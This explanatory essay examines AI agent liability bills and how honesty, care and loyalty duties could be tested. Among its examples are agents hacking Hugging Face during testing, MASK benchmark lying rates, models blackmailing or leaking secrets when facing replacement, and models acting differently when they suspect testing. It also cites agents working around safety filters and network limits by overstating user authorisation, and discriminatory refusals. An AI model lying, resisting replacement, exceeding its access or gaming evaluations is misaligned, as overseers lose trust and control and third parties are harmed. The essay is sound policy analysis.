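- The AI LEAD Act would class AI systems as products and let people bring federal product liability claims when one causes harm, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee.
- The Trump America AI Act, a draft from March 2026, would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains. Senate negotiators also wanted a duty of care for AI firms in a later draft, which Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described in September.
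- The CLAIM Act, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when agents cause harm, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported in October.
- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this part of it ambitious.

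A duty of care sounds like the one in "Superintelligence Strategy", but here it applies to the company, which may owe no damages for its agent's misbehavior if the company was careful. The SAFE AI Act could go further and let the hatchback's buyer recover damages from a developer that had done everything right, unless the final text excuses developers who took precautions.

The EU, by contrast, withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for liability rules after recent incidents with agents. Part of the debate is about who should be liable for harm that an agent causes during testing, before it goes on the market.

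That happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act evidently had such cases in mind. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". According to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

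California's claim is about the company's own conduct, so it does not depend on the agents having had duties. The claim fits "Superintelligence Strategy" if the duties there are instructions to developers. The paper's suggestion that developers share the blame for malicious use is less helpful, because no malicious user told the agents to attack. Ball's rule is simpler to apply than usual because OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so there was no separate user to share the blame even if the agents went far beyond their task. Product liability may fit badly, because OpenAI was testing the agents and had not sold them.

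Employer-style liability would matter most if OpenAI could show that its safeguards had been reasonable. That would weaken California's theory, but under the actual approach a court could still find that the agents had acted unlawfully and make OpenAI pay. The court would first have to decide whether the roughly 700 agents were one legal actor or 700, a question for which O'Keefe says courts may need new doctrine. The rights Salib and Goldstein propose would let Hugging Face sue the agents directly, but it could collect only what they owned.

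## Whether the duties can be specified and tested

Whoever owes the three duties, someone must be able to tell when an agent has breached one. A court would examine a single case after the harm, such as the sale of the hatchback with failing brakes, while a tester would put the agent through thousands of invented sales before anyone relied on it. The duty not to lie looks hardest for both to check because it depends on what the agent knew, but researchers have a better test for it than for the other two.

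### Catching an agent in a lie

Hendrycks and colleagues set mens rea aside elsewhere and address what an agent knew in one sentence. They argue that it is more feasible to establish a lie by an AI system than by a human because people can test AI systems. This argument has some merit. If a model is selling a car, a tester can return it to the point just before the sale and ask it, with no customer present, whether the brakes work. She can repeat this as often as she likes, whereas nobody can do it even once with a human salesman.

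The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released a test of this kind, called MASK, in the same month as the strategy paper. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which Hendrycks co-wrote, defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and intends somebody to accept as true. Each of the benchmark's roughly 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020.

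The tester finds the model's belief by asking about the fact three times in neutral terms, with two more indirect questions if the answer is a yes or no. Consistent answers count as a belief. The tester then gives the model a reason to say something false, for example by requesting a press statement for an organisation that the true figure would embarrass. A second model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares them. A claim that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie, but an evasive reply does not, nor does a contradiction from a model with no consistent belief. A model that gives the same wrong figure both times is counted as inaccurate but honest.

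Ren and colleagues tested 30 models in early 2025, and the models did badly. Among the ten whose lying rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6% of the examples, and Grok 2 most often, on 63%. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to be less honest. Instructing two small Llama 2 models to be truthful raised their honesty scores by only 9 to 12 percentage points.

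Scores have since risen considerably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided lying on 73.4% of the examples. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's results from April 2026, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model lied slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5, but less often than the other models compared. Anthropic uses the benchmark's public questions, which could end up in training data. Ren and colleagues keep another 500 private to detect this.

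Newer models are not always more honest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. If a system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) asks for false claims, Mythos 5.1 complies more often when it judges the harm to be low. Many people would do the same, and the law would usually allow it. "Superintelligence Strategy" would prohibit an AI agent from doing so, and a developer would therefore have to train out discretion that human employees routinely use.

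MASK suits the duty in one respect, because it measures only explicit falsehoods and doesn't penalise silence. The hatchback's agent could pass by praising the paintwork. MASK suits the duty less well when a model writes for somebody else. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarises the benchmark's categories, which include continuing a draft that already contains falsehoods and producing disinformation on request. A model that does either has helped somebody deceive, but a court might hesitate to say that the model itself lied, and could instead treat the help as a breach of reasonable care.

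Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automated verdict agreed with theirs in 86.4% of cases. That is good enough for comparing models, but a court deciding one buyer's claim could hardly rely on a method that errs about one time in seven. The court would also want to know what the agent believed on the day of the sale. A tester can recreate that day's conditions only if somebody has kept the same version of the model and everything it had read, so the advantage over human witnesses depends on good records.

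### What counts as knowing

MASK treats a belief as a pattern of consistent answers, and a court might want more. More than forty scholars discussed the problem at a meeting in Cambridge in August 2025, which Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises. One session compared two views of mental states. Realists try to establish the state the subject actually experiences. Interpretivists, like the philosopher Daniel Dennett, attribute whatever state most coherently explains the subject's behaviour. In a poll, participants split evenly between these views for humans. Most favoured some form of interpretivism for AI, though many remained sceptical that AI systems have mental states at all.

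An interpretivist judge could decide the hatchback case without settling whether software has experiences, or what they are like. Suppose the agent had the garage's report, refused every request for a test drive and suggested that the buyer skip an inspection. The best explanation would be that it knew about the brakes. A single false sentence in an advertisement would be harder to interpret, because carelessness would explain it equally well.

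Evidence from inside the model may help with such cases. Anthropic examined troubling transcripts, mostly from an early version of Opus 5, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. It repeatedly found that when the model invented facts, its internal activity represented them as inventions. It also found that the model represented some actions as destructive, or beyond what the user had asked for, at the moment it took them. A lawyer could use such descriptions much like an incriminating internal email. But another trained model writes the descriptions and may get them wrong, and a strict realist would object that they don't show that the model experienced anything.

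Regulators can sometimes write rules that don't depend on intent. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices cover systems that manipulate people even if no human intended them to. A legislature could also forbid false statements regardless of intent, but it would then punish an agent that repeated its owner's false claim in good faith.

Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that banning AI from lying threatens free speech less than banning people from lying. An early American ruling gives this some support. In 2025, a federal court hearing *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

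### How careful is careful enough

Testing for reasonable care doesn't require a theory of belief, but it does require many judgments about what is reasonable, and juries are expensive. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel (2025) examined whether language models could predict those judgments. When human jurors decide whether skipping a precaution was negligent, they give more weight to how common the precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness, which most legal scholars would emphasize. Lawfare reports that the models' answers showed the same bias, though they differed from human judgments on some other questions, and the results sometimes depended on the model.

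With this method, a developer could try a thousand variations on the faulty-brakes case and ask a simulated jury about each. But a model that gives sensible answers about negligence may still act negligently when selling a car. And if most private sellers never have their brakes checked, a model that shares the jurors' bias is likely to excuse an agent that also skips the check.

Human conduct may also be too low a standard for an agent that can read a car's entire service history in a second. The law already expects more of specialists. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a trustee, who must meet the standard of a prudent investor, and add that care includes being well informed before deciding. Kolt warns that a higher standard for specialised AI agents could backfire, because the richest developers might avoid it by offering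 only general-purpose agents and leave the specialised ones to smaller companies that build them less safely.

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed dropping the imaginary reasonable person and using accident rates. An AI would be unreasonable if it caused injury more often than all actors, human and AI together, doing the same kind of thing. Invented figures for car trips show how the rule would work:

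| | Human trips | Human injuries | AI trips | AI injuries | Combined injuries per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few AI drivers | 8 million | 80 | 2 million | 12 | 9.2 |
| Many AI drivers | 2 million | 20 | 8 million | 48 | 6.8 |

Humans cause 10 injuries per million trips in both rows, and AI drivers average 6. An AI system that causes 8 injuries per million trips passes in the first row and fails in the second, although its driving has not changed. The rule therefore becomes stricter as safe systems spread, without legislators having to revise it. This is good if the failing system's passengers switch to an average AI driver. But if the company withdraws its cars and they go back to human drivers, every million trips will produce two more injuries.

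The rule also needs a lot of data. A new system that has made 100,000 trips at the same underlying rate would have caused 0.8 injuries on average. With one injury, its rate would be 10 per million and it would fail in both rows, while with none it would pass, so the result at that stage is mostly luck. Few of the things agents do will ever generate statistics as good as those for driving. Taken literally, the rule also applies to a system's record, so an agent that hid the failing brakes from the hatchback's buyer could be reasonable if agents of its kind seldom hurt anyone. A court would still need the ordinary standard to judge what the agent did in that sale.

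Testers can directly check some parts of reasonable care, such as whether an agent believes strangers' claims without evidence, for example a man's false claim that he works in pest control. Anthropic measures how often a model treats an unverifiable claim of authority as verified, and found that the newer Mythos 5.1 does this slightly more often than Opus 5.

### Loyal to whom?

Loyalty is hard to test because it is deliberately open-ended. *AI Agents and the Law* explains that the duty exists because a principal cannot list everything the agent should and shouldn't do. A test is such a list, so an agent could pass every item and still betray its principal in a situation nobody had thought of.

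Some of the duties that go with loyalty are more concrete. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) mentions staying within one's authority, passing on information and keeping the principal's property separate from one's own. If an agent sells a hatchback for its owner, a tester can see from the logs whether it sold below his minimum price and whether the money reached his account. It is much harder to tell whether a more loyal agent would have got another $300.

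Participants at the Cambridge workshop overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet each of the conditions that traditionally justify fiduciary duties. According to Lawfare, this is a strong case for making either developers or the AI systems themselves fiduciaries of users. So this part of "Superintelligence Strategy" has more scholarly support than its brevity might suggest.

But an agent often serves several parties at once, as Benthall argued at the workshop. Suppose the hatchback's owner uses an online marketplace's sales agent, which runs on a third company's model. The owner wants the highest price and the marketplace wants a quick commission. Hendrycks and colleagues say that an agent should not serve conflicting interests at the same time, which would rule out this arrangement unless somebody decides that only the owner is the principal. A human broker can often continue after disclosing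 the conflict and getting the client's consent. An agent could do that too, but the owner would not be protected much if he consented by clicking through the marketplace's terms.

One suggestion at the workshop was to extend fiduciary duties to many parties, perhaps including the general public, and have the agent balance their interests. This may be more realistic, but it would make testing harder. The seller's agent could defend either silence or disclosure as a fair balance between owner and buyer, and a tester would struggle to mark either answer wrong. If care and loyalty are separate duties, the tester can at least see which one the agent has sacrificed.

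Researchers have made the most progress on the duty to keep the principal informed. Anthropic has one model stage thousands of scenarios for the model under study while another scores the results. The scores cover whether the model leaves out facts that the user would clearly find important, conceals careless work or claims to have finished a task when it hasn't. In a separate test, Anthropic gave flawed datasets or analysis code to Opus 5, which pointed out the flaws every time. But Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about, which leaves the principal poorly informed.

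### Whether the agent behaves the same untested

In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, the independent researcher Katalina Hernandez Delgado accepts that legislators could give agents duties but doubts that engineers can make agents keep them. She fears "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during evaluation and stops when oversight weakens. She cites experiments from 2025 in which Anthropic put 16 leading models to work in simulated companies. When the models faced replacement or a conflict with the company's goals, all of them did something harmful in at least some runs, such as blackmail or leaking secrets. Explicit instructions not to do so reduced this behavior but did not stop it. In another experiment, five of 25 models were more willing to produce harmful output when they appeared to believe they were in real use.

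Another of Delgado's objections applies directly to the "spirit of the law". An agent that follows the letter of a rule will find loopholes. To follow the spirit, it must work out the rule's purpose, which takes moral and social judgment, so its developer must still choose values. This is a serious problem for a proposal whose main attraction is that nobody has to agree on a moral theory first. It doesn't defeat the proposal, because an agent could infer a law's purpose as judges do, from its text, its history and earlier cases, which narrow the range of reasonable answers. But developers would still have to decide what the agent should do when those sources don't settle the law's purpose.

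Another encouraging result came in 2025, when researchers at the Luxembourg Tech School sent eight models 322 requests for help with violating the laws of war, and most of the models refused more than 90% of them. Delgado points out that the requests were blatant. She proposes a benchmark that would also test whether an agent keeps refusing in long, hostile conversations and whether it refuses lawful requests.

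Newer models make her worry about evaluation more pressing. In findings that Anthropic reproduces, the UK AI Security Institute reports that Opus 5 was right 95% of the time when asked to tell real usage data from synthetic imitations. The model seldom mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test, but the institute could not rule out that it recognised the test and acted on that silently. Anthropic's readings of the model's internal activity also suggest this is possible, since an early version of Opus 5 represented a grader during an expense audit although nobody had mentioned one. A certificate based on test scores alone would therefore give little assurance, though none of this proves that the model behaves worse when unobserved.

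### Too much obedience, and too much zeal

An agent can also be too law-abiding. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and legislators write many rules assuming that nobody will enforce them to the letter. Lawfare gives the example of European privacy law, where comprehensive automated monitoring could enforce rules that authorities now rarely apply. Automatic caution can also be unfair. An agent that had learned that men commit more violent crimes might answer a woman's question about rat poison but refuse to answer a man's, which could be unlawful discrimination. "Superintelligence Strategy" avoids some of these problems by choosing three duties over the whole of the law, though its rule on prohibited acts brings much of the criminal law back in.

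Models' ignorance of the law is becoming less of an obstacle. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, and by spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 was getting several A+ grades. Models have improved greatly since then. However, these exams don't test whether an agent would notice a legal problem unprompted while selling a car, because exam candidates know there is a problem to find. Laws also differ by place, so an agent that passes a test on British car sales may still get Texas law wrong.

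The best evidence on conduct comes from monitoring agents in use. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Opus 5, it found occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. It also found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safeguards, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs for each model, but a service that produced ten million outputs a day could still have hundreds of them daily.

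In these cases the models were trying to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign that they had goals of their own. A stronger duty of loyalty would do little to stop this behaviour and might encourage it. The agents needed to show more care toward everyone else and more candour with the user about what they were doing.
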